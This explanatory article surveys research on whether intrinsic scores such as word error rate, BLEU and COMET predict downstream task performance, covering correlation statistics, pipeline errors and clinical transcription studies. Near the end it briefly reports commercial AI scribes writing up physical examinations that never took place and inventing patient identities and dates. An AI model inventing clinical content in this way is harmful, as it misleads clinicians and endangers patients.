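# Whether intrinsic benchmark scores predict performance on downstream AI tasks

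## Intrinsic scores, downstream scores and how the link is measured

Most AI systems contain parts that developers can test separately. A voice assistant, for example, has a speech recogniser, which turns sound into text, and a language model, which acts on the text. An intrinsic score measures one such part, or one property of a model, on its own narrow subtask, usually against a reference answer. The usual intrinsic score for a speech recogniser is word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. A downstream score, also called an extrinsic or end-task score, measures success on the task the part serves, such as whether the assistant booked the right flight.

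People often treat intrinsic scores as forecasts of downstream performance. They expect a speech recogniser that gets fewer words wrong to make a better assistant, and a model that scores higher on a test to do better work. This assumes that intrinsic scores have predictive validity, a term from psychological testing for how well a score forecasts a separate outcome that matters. To test that assumption, researchers have to collect intrinsic and downstream scores for the same systems and compare them.

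### Where the distinction comes from

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from natural language processing. *Evaluating natural language processing systems* (Galliers and Sparck Jones, 1993), a Cambridge technical report, laid out a framework for testing language software, and a book with the same title followed in 1996. In the book, intrinsic criteria concern a system's objective, meaning what it is supposed to produce. Extrinsic criteria concern its function, meaning what it contributes to a larger "set-up" of people, equipment and purposes around it.

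*Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a workshop report on a talk by Karen Sparck Jones, reproduces the book's example of a translation system. Translation quality is an intrinsic criterion, and how easily human editors can correct the translations is an extrinsic one. If the system being evaluated includes the editors, the speed at which they and the software produce finished text becomes an intrinsic criterion, and the extrinsic one is whether that text is useful to somebody, for example for scanning foreign literature. The same number can therefore be a downstream score for a component and an intrinsic score for the system that contains it.

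Sparck Jones's *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994) described a trade-off between testing a complete system and testing one component. A test of the complete system shows plainly whether it does its job but does little to explain why. Testing a component is more analytic but riskier, because the tester may impose a standard that the application does not need. Her examples of bad practice included using word error rate beyond its legitimate uses and giving too much weight to internal objects such as parse trees, the diagrams of grammatical structure that a parser produces. Parsers became a stock illustration of the distinction. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) contrasts the accuracy of a parser's output with its effect on a larger application, such as one that extracts answers from documents.

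### Why intrinsic scores dominate

Three decades of such advice have not changed the habit much. In *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework*, Bojic, Chen and colleagues (2023) reviewed 173 papers that used human judges, drawn from five leading computational linguistics conferences. Of these, 153 (88 percent) reported only intrinsic evaluation, 7 reported only extrinsic evaluation and 13 had some of both. Bojic and colleagues attribute this to simplicity, low cost, the ease of tracking progress and the difficulty of designing a test that resembles real use. The last reason probably matters a good deal here, since these teams had already taken the trouble to find human judges.

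*That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?* (Belz, 2009) points out that a single downstream experiment is often affordable. The cost adds up because researchers must repeat the experiment for every data set and every new group of systems. Once a set of reference answers has been made, using it to score each additional system costs almost nothing. It also gives the same result on every run, unlike a trial with people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates scoring by fixed rules as having very low cost, perfect reproducibility and low to medium validity, while live tests on real users take months and have low reproducibility and very high validity.

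Reiter (2026) writes in *NLG Evaluation* that text-generating systems are still evaluated mainly by their performance on test sets. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) cites a survey that found measurements of real-world effects in about 0.1 percent of computational linguistics papers, though the exact share is hard to determine.

Belz also collected cases in which better intrinsic scores did not mean better downstream performance. Doctors in one experiment rated graphs of medical data above written descriptions of the same data, but made better diagnostic decisions with the text. In a comparison of 15 systems that generate descriptions of objects, eight intrinsic measures agreed well with one another, but their correlations with three measures of how people performed with the descriptions were either not significant or negative. Agreement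 among intrinsic scores is thus weak evidence that any of them predicts downstream performance. Belz proposed running the expensive downstream experiment once to check whether the intrinsic score tracks its results, and relying on the intrinsic score afterwards if it does.

### Testing a predictor

Checking whether one score tracks another takes some statistics. Here are five imaginary systems with both scores, in percent:

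| System | Intrinsic score | Downstream score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 61 |
| B | 93 | 66 |
| C | 90 | 64 |
| D | 75 | 50 |
| E | 60 | 35 |

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For each system one takes the distance of its intrinsic score x from the average x̄, and of its downstream score y from the average ȳ, and computes

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

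The result runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. For the five systems it is 0.97.

Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only how closely the two scores agree on the order of the systems. Here it is 0.70, because A comes first on the intrinsic score and third downstream. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs of systems that both scores order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60.

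Unlike these figures, regret measures how much downstream performance a buyer loses by choosing the wrong system. It is the downstream score of the best available system minus that of the system with the highest intrinsic score. Someone who picks A on its intrinsic score gets a downstream score of 61 when B would have given 66, so the regret is 5 points. Choosing by intrinsic score can lead to a poor choice even when the correlation is 0.97.

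The reason is that D and E do badly on both scores. Without them, the correlation drops from 0.97 to −0.50 among A, B and C, although no score has changed. Statisticians call this range restriction, meaning that a correlation weakens when the systems compared all fall within a narrow band. If the downstream score equals the intrinsic score plus an unrelated remainder, the correlation is r = s / √(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the intrinsic scores and e is that of the remainder. When e is 5 points, r is 0.95 for widely spread systems with s = 15, but 0.37 for systems with s = 2. The two scores are related in the same way in both cases, so the difference in r comes only from the choice of systems.

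This happens with real data. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared automatic scores with expert judgements of three commercial models' translations of the ancient physician Galen. The scores correlated significantly with the judgements only on the text where translation quality varied widely. A weak correlation among the best few systems therefore does not prove that a score is useless in general. But buyers and regulators mostly compare the best few systems, so a strong correlation that depends on including poor ones is of little help to them.

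A score can also predict well and still be redundant. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) examines scores that rate how an AI agent carried out a task. A development team already knows whether the agent's result passed its check and how much the run cost, so the useful test is whether the rating predicts anything beyond what those two facts predict. Psychologists call this added predictive power incremental validity. Whether the agent ratings had it depended on which judge supplied them.

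### Whole systems and single inputs

Correlations also depend on what counts as a data point. A system-level correlation has one point for each system, with scores averaged over a whole test set. An item-level correlation has one point for each input, such as a sentence, and measures how well the score for that input predicts its downstream result. Someone choosing a translation engine needs the system-level correlation, while someone who wants software to stop individual bad translations before they do damage needs the item-level one.

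A study of machine translation from 2022 shows how far the two can part. Automatic translation metrics had by then a record of agreeing with human judges about which systems were better, at least for some language pairs. Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, asked whether the same metrics could tell a usable sentence from an unusable one. They worked with three tasks:

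- semantic parsing, in which a model turns a question about flights into a database query
- question answering, in which a model finds the answer in a paragraph
- dialogue state tracking, in which a model keeps a record of what a customer wants, such as a cheap restaurant in the centre of town

In the main experiments, each task had a model trained on English. The researchers used a translation system to translate test inputs from other languages into English, then gave the translations to the model. They kept only inputs that the model handled correctly in the original English version, so that a failure on the translated version could be attributed to the translation. In one example, a Chinese user asks whether Cambridge has any Jamaican food, but the system translates this as a question about whether Cambridge has "a good meal in Jamaica", and the model looks for restaurants in the wrong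 country.

The researchers scored every translation with nine metrics. Some, like BLEU, count the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. Others, like COMET, are neural networks trained on human ratings. For each metric, the researchers used separate development data to choose a cut-off score for labelling translations good or bad, then compared the labels with whether the task succeeded. They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's correlation applied to yes-or-no data.

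The best single metric reached 0.23 on semantic parsing, 0.14 on question answering and 0.26 on dialogue tracking. Moghe and colleagues class anything below 0.3 as negligible. That threshold is a convention, and most of the metrics did beat random guessing, but none came close to being usable for detecting failures. Combining the top three by majority vote hardly helped, which suggests that they were wrong about the same sentences.

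One translation of a flight request lost the words "United Airlines", which ruins a database query, yet COMET gave it 0.51, far above the cut-off of −0.028. A correct translation about flying from Miami to Cleveland got −0.1. Researchers examined translations that COMET had wrongly marked as bad and found no error in about half of those from parsing and question answering, and in 73 percent of those from dialogue tracking. Many just used different words from the reference. The tasks also tolerated different errors, so no single quality score can fit all three. Clumsy grammar spoiled question answering but did no harm to parsing or dialogue tracking, while "Lester" for "Leicester" made dialogue tracking fail.

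The study has some limits. In the researchers' sample, the task models themselves caused 25 percent of the failures in parsing, 20 percent in question answering and 5 percent in dialogue tracking. The scoring also gave no credit for partly correct answers. Both would lower the correlations somewhat. The 2022 metrics are also no longer the newest.

More recent work finds the same split between whole systems and single segments. *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025) describes experiments in which language models used as judges of translation compared whole systems more accurately than the older metrics, but did worse than trained metrics such as COMET on single segments. For *MAPS* (2025), Hofman, Brokman and colleagues translated tasks for AI agents into eleven languages and had native speakers rate a quarter of the translations. Ratings of adequacy (faithfulness to the meaning) and fluency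 did not predict whether the agent got the task right. Answerability, a judgement of whether a person could still confidently solve the task from the translation, tracked success best. Range restriction may partly explain this, since adequacy averaged 4.43 and fluency 4.59 on a five-point scale, which leaves little room for variation.

In *Talk2Agent*, Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a computer-using agent spoken instructions for fifty tasks through ten voice interfaces, then compared several transcript metrics with the agent's success. Across the 500 combinations of task and interface, the best general-purpose metric had a correlation of 0.29 with success. When both were averaged for each interface, the correlation was 0.92. Averaging raises the correlation because the effects of an easy instruction or an unlucky run largely cancel out over fifty tasks, leaving the consistent differences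 between interfaces.

The figure of 0.92 is somewhat suspect, however, because the ten interfaces fall into two groups. On the full benchmark, the four that used the recogniser Parakeet completed 24 to 25 percent of the work, while the six that used Gemini or plain text completed 36 to 43 percent. Any metric that separates the Parakeet interfaces from the rest will therefore appear to predict performance well. Chiba and colleagues also designed a metric around the requirements the benchmark grades. It did best on single tasks, at 0.47, but did worse than the general-purpose metric on the ten interface means.

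Translation scores can predict performance on other benchmarks well when the comparison covers a broad range of ability. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested within each model whether the languages it translates into well are also those in which it does well on other benchmarks. For Phi-4, the median correlation was 0.91 with the best translation metric and 0.79 with BLEU. Across 115 languages, translation quality and reading comprehension correlated at 0.94. Each data point is a language, and a model's ability varies greatly between languages, so the range is very wide. Some of the other correlations used as few as three languages. The reading test also takes its passages from one of the translation test sets, so the two scores are not wholly independent. The link was weaker for school mathematics (median 0.72)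 and for exam questions that depend on local knowledge (0.62). Issaka and colleagues recommend using translation scores for a first screening, followed by tests on the tasks themselves, and their evidence supports that use.

The choice of downstream task can matter as much as the level of comparison. In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) had people use machine-written summaries from one set of summarisers to answer questions, to sort articles by topic and to judge how similar two articles were. Fourteen automatic metrics tracked how useful the summaries were for answering questions, but most failed to track their usefulness for sorting or judging similarity. Some translation researchers have responded by building usefulness into the score. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025) proposes grading a translation by whether it lets a reader answer comprehension questions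 about the original.

### Error rates in a chain of components

Many systems are pipelines, in which each component works on the output of the one before. The obvious way to estimate a pipeline's success rate is to multiply the success rates of its components. In *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems* (1994), Rayner, Carter and colleagues tested this method on a system that translated spoken English questions about air travel into Swedish. They ran 1,001 unseen utterances through it and had skilled judges assess each of four stages: speech recognition, grammatical analysis, a faster analysis with a grammar specialised to air travel, and the production of Swedish text. When a stage made an error that they could correct, they gave the next stage the corrected version. This let them score later stages on hard inputs that would otherwise have reached those stages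 with errors.

The four error rates were 21.2, 15.9, 10.3 and 21.8 percent. If errors at different stages had nothing to do with one another, the share of utterances that survive all four would be

0.788 × 0.841 × 0.897 × 0.782 = 0.465,

and the system would fail on 53.5 percent. In fact 539 of the 1,001 utterances came through every stage correctly, so the failure rate was 46.2 percent. Multiplication had overestimated it by a factor of 1.16.

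The explanation is that the stages stumbled over the same utterances. Two stages that each fail on one input in five will together spoil 36 percent of inputs if their failures are unrelated, but only 20 percent if they fail on the same ones. The repaired inputs let Rayner and colleagues measure the overlap:

| Stage | Failure rate when earlier stages had succeeded | Failure rate after repair of an earlier error |
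|---|---|---|
| Grammatical analysis | 10.5% | 36.3% |
| Specialised grammar | 7.5% | 25.2% |
| Swedish text | 17.5% | 36.7% |

The grammatical analysis was about three and a half times as likely to fail on utterances that the recogniser had got wrong, even when the analyser received a perfect transcript. Multiplying the rates in the middle column does give the observed success rate (0.788 × 0.895 × 0.925 × 0.825 = 0.538), but those rates can be obtained only by running the stages together.

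The gap did not seem to come from long sentences, which are hard for every stage. When Rayner and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 688 utterances of ten words or fewer, the gap did not shrink. Multiplication predicted 45.1 percent failure against 37.8 percent observed, an overestimate by a factor of 1.19. The researchers thought a more likely cause was that all the components had learned from similar data, or from developers who concentrated on common phrasings, so an unusual sentence was unusual for all of them. They did not test this directly.

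Forecasts of how AI agents will manage long tasks use the same multiplication, and there too a task that is hard at one step may be hard at others. In Rayner and colleagues' tests, the grammatical analyser failed on 15.9 percent of utterances when given correct transcripts of all of them, but on only 10.5 percent of those the recogniser had transcribed correctly, because the recogniser had already failed on many of the hard sentences. They concluded that the language-processing part of such a system cannot be meaningfully measured in isolation, which is somewhat stronger than these figures support.

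## Word error rate and understanding speech

Researchers have compared word error rate (WER) with downstream results for more than twenty years. To compute it, software lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript so that as few edits as possible separate the two. If S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the length of the correct transcript, then

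WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a traveller says "do not book the late flight to Boston" and the recogniser outputs "do book the late flight to Austin please". It has dropped "not", replaced "Boston" with "Austin" and added "please". The correct transcript has eight words, so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. For a whole test set, researchers usually divide the total number of errors by the total number of words in the correct transcripts, so a long utterance counts for more than a short one.

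WER gives every error the same weight. A transcript with only the missing "not" would score 12.5 percent, and so would one with only the added "please", although the first error reverses the request and the second doesn't change it. If every recogniser made harmful and harmless errors in the same proportion, the one with the lowest WER would still make the fewest harmful errors. WER becomes misleading when two recognisers, or two recording conditions, differ in the kind of errors as well as the number.

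### Air-travel queries

Wang, Acero and Chelba found a clear case of this at Microsoft, which they reported in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy* (2003). Speech recognisers of that period used a language model to estimate which word sequences were likely. This was usually a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Wang and colleagues trained a trigram model on 5,798 sentences about air travel.

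They compared it with a model designed for understanding, which specified the requests the system could handle, such as showing flights or finding ground transport. Each request had slots for details like the departure city, and ready-made grammars covered cities, dates and similar expressions. The researchers trained this model to recover the right meaning instead of predicting the words, using only about 1,700 sentences labelled with their meanings.

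The test set had 469 sentences. The same understanding program processed the transcripts from both versions of the recogniser, so any difference in errors came from the transcripts. Task errors are requests that the program assigned to the wrong type, out of six possible types. Slot errors are details that it got wrong, missed or added.

| Recogniser | Language model | WER | Task errors | Slot errors |
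|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Trigram | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial | Understanding model | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Trained on air-travel speech | Trigram | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Trained on air-travel speech | Understanding model | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| None (correct transcript) | None | 0% | 2.3% | 5.1% |

With the commercial recogniser, the understanding model raised WER by a relative 46 percent but cut task errors by 29 percent and slot errors by 15.5 percent. The paper's abstract gives the drop in slot errors as up to 17 percent, slightly more than its figures support. The program also made some mistakes on correct transcripts. Excluding these, the slot errors that recognition added fell from 6.5 to 4.7 points, or by more than a quarter.

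The result arose because the understanding model made more errors in connecting phrases, where it had little training data, but fewer in the details that the program needed. When one speaker said "find me a flight that flies from Memphis to Tacoma", the trigram version got every word right, while the understanding model produced "find me a flight the flights from Memphis to Tacoma", a WER of 20 percent. The program still found the right request and both cities, because the two wrong words only introduced the details of the flight. When another speaker said "list the originating cities for Alaska airlines", the trigram version produced "list the originating is the cities for last the airlines", which loses the airline. The understanding model inserted "fit" after "originating" but kept "Alaska", because its grammars constrained what could fill a slot.

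Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a recogniser that was trained on recordings of air-travel queries and searched more thoroughly for the best transcript. The understanding model still had a lower task error rate than the trigram, at 3.8 against 6.8 percent, but their slot error rates were almost equal, at 8.8 and 9.0 percent. A cruder version of the understanding model, with a WER of 9.2 percent, had a slot error rate of 10.3 percent, worse than the trigram's. The researchers thought that slot errors, which depend on the exact words, follow WER more closely when WER is low. The understanding model also introduced some errors because it had learned that a state often follows a city. It turned "New York City area" into "New York City Arizona", and the program treated Arizona as a destination detail.

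The same figures contain some evidence in favour of WER. With every language model tested, replacing the commercial recogniser with the better one reduced WER, task errors and slot errors together. A better match to the sound of the recordings probably removes errors of every kind, while a different language model changes which errors occur. WER was therefore useful for measuring improvements within one design, but a poor guide for choosing between designs.

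The experiment was small. The gap in task errors was about 11 sentences with the first recogniser and 14 with the second, and the paper reports no significance test. The understanding model was also far too slow to deploy. On the commercial recogniser it took 180 times the length of the recording to run, while the trigram took half the length of the recording.

Later work found the same divergence in other applications. He, Deng and Acero, in *Why Word Error Rate Is Not A Good Metric*, tuned a speech recogniser to improve translations of its transcripts. The translations scored 1.5 points higher on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference, but WER got worse. BLEU is itself an intrinsic score, so the experiment did not measure how useful the translations were to readers. *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested language models that corrected transcripts of speech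 impaired by weak or poorly controlled muscles. One model improved the scores for meaning and for the task but made WER worse. Another gave the lowest WER, at 18.79 percent, while a third did best at extracting details.

### When people use the transcript

The link can disappear altogether when a person does the downstream work. In *Automatic Human Utility Evaluation of ASR Systems*, Favre, Cheung and colleagues (2013) asked people to play newly hired managers who had to find out what design teams had decided in recorded meetings. They had 25 minutes for meetings of 32 to 48 minutes. They navigated the video using a clickable summary built from either a correct transcript or one of four automatic transcripts with average WERs between 26.8 and 49.2 percent. Participants gained points for the decisions and arguments they found and lost points for reporting decisions that nobody had made.

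Across 98 participants, WER had effectively no correlation with these scores (0.017). But the task gave WER little chance to affect them. Participants could listen to the recording wherever the transcript made no sense, and some were better than others at finding decisions. Even the correct transcripts did not always lead to higher scores. Favre and colleagues also cite an earlier study of spoken dialogue systems, by Sanders and Le, in which WER correlated highly with task completion. Transcription errors would probably do more harm in software that works only from the transcript, because it cannot go back and listen to the recording.

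### How many errors a task can tolerate

Most such studies compare a few recognisers at whatever WER they happen to reach. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, instead controlled the amount of error directly. Their framework, ENDow, works in four steps:

1. Text-to-speech software turns correct transcripts into clean recordings.
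2. Further software adds echo and office noise, with the noise at five levels of loudness.
3. A recogniser (a small version of OpenAI's Whisper) transcribes the clean and noisy recordings. With the correct transcript, this gives seven versions of each conversation, with WERs from 0 to about 90 percent.
4. A language model performs the task on every version.

The result is a curve of task performance against WER. The researchers use it to find the noise-toleration point, the lowest WER at which the task score is significantly below the score on correct transcripts. They tested four language models (Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini) on summarising meetings, answering questions about interviews and court cases, and labelling each utterance in a meeting by its function, such as a question or a statement.

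For summaries, the noise-toleration point was around 20 percent WER, with a range of 7 to 30 percent across models. Below that point, more accurate transcripts brought no detectable gain. A figure like this could help a team decide whether to pay for a better recogniser, but it depends partly on the size of the test. With more conversations, the margins of error would shrink and a smaller drop in quality would count as significant. On the labelling task, the models seemed to tolerate a great deal of noise, but mainly because they did badly even on correct transcripts. Their accuracy was between 30 and 48 percent, while an earlier system built for the task had reached 60 percent.

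The ranking of models changed with the noise level. GPT-4o-mini's summaries ranked first when WER was low and last when it was high. In question answering, GPT-4o-mini led on clean transcripts, but Llama 3.1 overtook it as errors increased. A model chosen on clean text may therefore be the wrong one for a noisy call centre. The summary result calls for some caution because GPT-4o-mini also judged the summaries, and the models' overall scores across all noise levels did not differ significantly.

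Shapira and colleagues next corrected one type of word at a time, such as all the verbs or all the names, and measured the effect. Because some types are more common than others, they divided the relative gain in the task score by the square root of the reduction in WER. For GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions, correcting names of people, places and organisations scored 0.31, against 0.09 for verbs and 0.07 for adverbs. For summarising, the figures were 0.50, 0.07 and −0.02. But Llama 3.1's summaries benefited more from corrections to nouns in general, and for labelling utterances, small grammatical words were often among the more useful corrections, which fits earlier research on that task.

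One comparison held WER roughly constant. Correcting all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the worst transcripts lowered their WER from about 90 to about 40 percent. GPT-4o-mini wrote much better summaries from the corrected transcripts than from uncorrected ones that also had a WER of about 40 percent. These experiments used only synthetic voices, one kind of noise and small models from 2024, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to newer systems.

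### Equal edits, unequal harm

Voice agents that act on requests allow an even stricter comparison. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, took 210 requests and made single changes to the transcript of each, matched so that WER was the same. In a request to set the temperature to 22, for example, they changed "the" to "a" in one version and "22" to "32" in another. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then chose the action. The researchers recorded how far its accuracy fell below its accuracy on the unchanged transcripts:

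| Type of word changed | Loss in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Negation | 25.7 |
| Number | 21.9 |
| Name | 17.1 |
| Word that signals the type of request | 12.4 |
| Other detail needed for the action | 9.5 |
| Small grammatical word | 2.9 |
| Other word with no role in the action | 1.4 |

The order was the same with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. Errors made by real speech recognisers followed a similar pattern. The action failed for 20 of the 42 transcripts with a negation error and 35 of the 104 with a number error, but only 19 of the 201 with an error in a small grammatical word. Many of these transcripts contained several errors, so not every failure can be attributed to the error type listed.

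*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same weakness in logs of voice agents for telecom and retail customers. Recognition errors occurred mainly in names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. These errors led to repeated questions and transfers to human staff, sometimes even after customers had spelled out their names.

Yet WER put whole recognisers in the right order. Wang, Su and Xiong ran 594 recorded requests through three of them:

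| Transcript | WER | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | 0% | 82.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 73.2% |
| Paraformer | 8.1% | 71.9% |

This fits the difference between system-level and item-level prediction. Over hundreds of requests, each recogniser makes a wide mix of errors, and the total matters more than how serious any one of them is. However, there were only three recognisers, and the best and worst differed by only 18 correct actions.

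### Clinical conversations

The mix of errors matters most in medicine, and two recent studies measured it directly. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) collected patients' utterances from 42 conversations. Half were real follow-up calls made by an automated agent after cataract surgery, and half were mock general practice consultations. Google's Chirp recogniser transcribed the calls, and Deepgram's Nova-3 transcribed the consultations.

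Two eye clinicians compared what the patient had said with what the recogniser had produced for 298 utterances. They could see the preceding turns of the conversation. For each utterance, they judged whether someone who had only the automatic transcript would have understood the patient's condition differently, choosing between no change, a change with minimal clinical impact and a change with significant clinical impact.

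The two clinicians gave the same label to 79 percent of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54. This moderate agreement limits how well any automatic score could do. Most of the disagreements were between no change and minimal impact. The clinicians then met to settle on a final label for every pair.

WER had a Kendall correlation of 0.21 with these labels. The other scores that count edits did about as well. BLEU did worse, at 0.13 for its strictest version, with the sign reversed so that a higher value means more harm. The highest correlation, 0.42, came from a small neural network that estimates whether each version of the sentence implies the other. In one example, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient's answer began "Not throat", which the recogniser transcribed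 as "not so". WER was only 12 percent, but the clinicians rated the error as significant because the transcript lost the patient's denial of a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. Another patient, when asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", which became "it's sitting fine actually". WER was 33 percent, but the meaning was preserved. All 28 automatic scores were better for the first transcript than for the second, although the researchers had picked these two cases to illustrate the problem.

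The choice of utterances strongly affects these correlations. Ellis and colleagues left out every utterance that the recogniser had transcribed perfectly and added mock-consultation utterances with WERs of 40 percent or more, so the average WER in the sample was about 51 percent, which is not typical of either recogniser in normal use. A perfect transcript has a WER of zero and cannot change anyone's understanding, so each omitted utterance would have counted as a correct prediction. Including them would have raised the correlation, perhaps by a lot.

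The low figure still shows that, once a recogniser has made an error in an utterance, the utterance's WER barely indicates how serious the error is, so it is not a reliable way to flag dangerous transcripts. But the study cannot show whether switching to a recogniser with a lower WER would give a clinic fewer dangerous errors, because each group of conversations went through only one recogniser.

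### The paired noise test

*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, June 2026) tested AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical notes. It used recordings of 272 whole consultations with actors as patients, about 52 hours in all. The researchers mixed each recording with either steady background noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic or other people's speech. Whisper large-v3 transcribed every version, and the same language model, Qwen3-235B, turned each transcript into a structured note. Each noisy recording had a clean version of the same consultation, so differences in the patients' cases could not explain the results.

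To score the notes, the researchers had GPT-5.2 list the clinical facts in the correct transcripts, and physicians corrected the lists. GPT-5.2 then compared each note with its list and rated it from 1 to 5. A note rated 1 or 2 counted as unsafe, meaning it had at least one major error that could plausibly put the patient at greater risk. In the table, fewer decibels means louder noise relative to the conversation. The note counts are calculated from the percentages.

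| Recording | WER | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 16.54% | 13.60% (37) |
| Steady noise, 15 decibels | 17.25% | 27.21% (74) |
| Steady noise, 10 decibels | 18.02% | 25.74% (70) |
| Steady noise, 5 decibels | 20.63% | 40.44% (110) |
| Other speech, 5 decibels | 54.68% | 91.54% (249) |

The mildest steady noise raised WER by only 0.71 points but doubled the number of unsafe notes, which nobody looking only at WER would have expected. Jiang and colleagues quote errors in which "three or four flights of stairs" became "three or four steps" and "the last two hours" became "the last two days". In another, the recogniser dropped "don't", so a patient who had not seen a circular rash seemed to report one.

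The contrast is partly due to the units. The consultations lasted about eleven and a half minutes on average, so each probably contained well over a thousand words, and 0.71 points would be roughly ten additional wrong words. One of those is enough to make a note unsafe. The change in WER is also a net figure, so if noise causes some errors and removes others, the transcript changes in more places than the figure shows. The researchers counted 273 new factual errors in the notes for every 100 additional word errors, which is some evidence that this happened. The paper emphasises negation errors, but they cannot explain much of the first jump, because they affected 52 consultations without noise and 55 with the mildest noise.

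With steady noise, the number of unsafe notes fell from 74 to 70 as the noise grew from its mildest level to the middle one, and then rose to 110. The drop of four notes could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the doubling as a precise estimate. The study also had no control in which the transcript changed without getting worse, so some of the jump may reflect how sensitive the note-writing model is to any change in its input. Across the whole table, conditions with higher WER had more unsafe notes, apart from that one reversal, but WER was a very poor guide to the size of the differences.

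A language model, GPT-5.2, rated which notes were unsafe. Physicians had checked the lists of facts, but the paper doesn't compare the model's ratings of the notes with physicians' ratings. This need not affect the comparison between clean and noisy recordings much if the model was equally strict with both, but it makes the absolute rates less certain. Such rates also depend on which failures are counted. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, found at least one verified failure in 31.3 percent of notes. The rate was 24.8 percent without invented identities and invented dates, which access to the patient's record would have prevented. Some scribes also wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. Invented examinations are not transcription errors, so no score for the speech recogniser would reveal them.

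Jiang and colleagues also kept the transcripts the same but added a second step to the note-writing stage, which removed any safety-critical statement that no exact quotation from the transcript supported. In the loudest steady noise, the share of unsafe notes fell from 40.44 to 33.46 percent, while WER stayed at 20.63 percent. The harm a given WER causes therefore depends on the software that uses the transcript.

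### Replacements for word error rate

Researchers have proposed many scores to replace or supplement WER. Each needs the test that Belz recommended for intrinsic scores in general, an experiment that compares the score with downstream results. Few of the proposed scores have passed a convincing test of this kind.

The simplest proposal is to count only the errors that fall on important words. Entity error rate does this for names and similar terms. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (Deng, Fan and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) uses it to evaluate a language model that describes the context of a recording before transcribing the words. Compared with a standard design, WER fell by 8.7 percent and entity errors by 16.9 percent, but the researchers did not test how much the improvement helped in any application. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) restricts WER to a fixed list of 19,373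 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. Behling checked the list's coverage against a provincial list of insured medicines, and the matching of terms against labelled medical text, but neither check involves a clinical result.

Correcting names helped most in many of ENDow's tests, which gives the idea some indirect support. But errors in negations and numbers did more harm than errors in names in the matched edits to voice commands. A list of medical terms would also miss errors like the missing "don't" before the mention of the circular rash.

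Semantic distance is meant to reflect the meaning of the whole sentence. A neural network converts the correct transcript and the recogniser's output into two lists of numbers, or vectors, and the score is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Kim, Arora and colleagues at Facebook introduced the measure in *Semantic Distance* (2021). In their example, the correct transcript is "This is a cat". The outputs "This is the cat" and "This is a cap" both have a WER of 25 percent, but semantic distances of 0.0077 and 0.0157.

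Kim and colleagues tested semantic distance on downstream tasks by comparing sets of transcripts that had the same WER but different semantic distances. At a WER of 6.16 percent, software identified what the user wanted in 94.28 percent of cases with the higher-distance set and 96.22 percent with the lower-distance set. At a WER of 7.44 percent, its score for finding names was 0.590 with the higher-distance set and 0.846 with the lower-distance set.

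But these sets were artificial. The researchers made the worse ones by inserting random words, replacing correct words with random ones, or deleting words at random. They made the better ones by adding articles or changing the order of two words. Almost any sensible measure of meaning would separate the two. They also tried a realistic improvement to the recogniser, which lowered both WER and semantic distance and slightly raised task performance, so it gives no reason to prefer one score to the other. In the clinical study by Ellis and colleagues, scores of this type correlated with the clinicians' labels at 0.32 and 0.37, which was better than WER but still too weak to pick out dangerous errors.

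A third approach uses language models to test whether a recogniser's output preserves the information in the speech. Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models*, had one model write questions about the correct transcript. A second model answered them twice, once from the correct transcript and once from the recogniser's output, and a third compared the answers. The answer error rate is the share of answers that differ. It sometimes ranked recognisers differently from WER. On recordings of audiobooks, wav2vec2-large had a WER of 2.76 percent and an answer error rate of 26.43 percent, while Whisper large had 4.41 and 25.40 percent.

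It is impossible to tell which ranking is right without an outside result to compare them with. It also seems odd that a recogniser with fewer than three errors per hundred words would change a quarter of the answers. Some of that disagreement may come from the models that produce and compare the answers instead of the transcripts.

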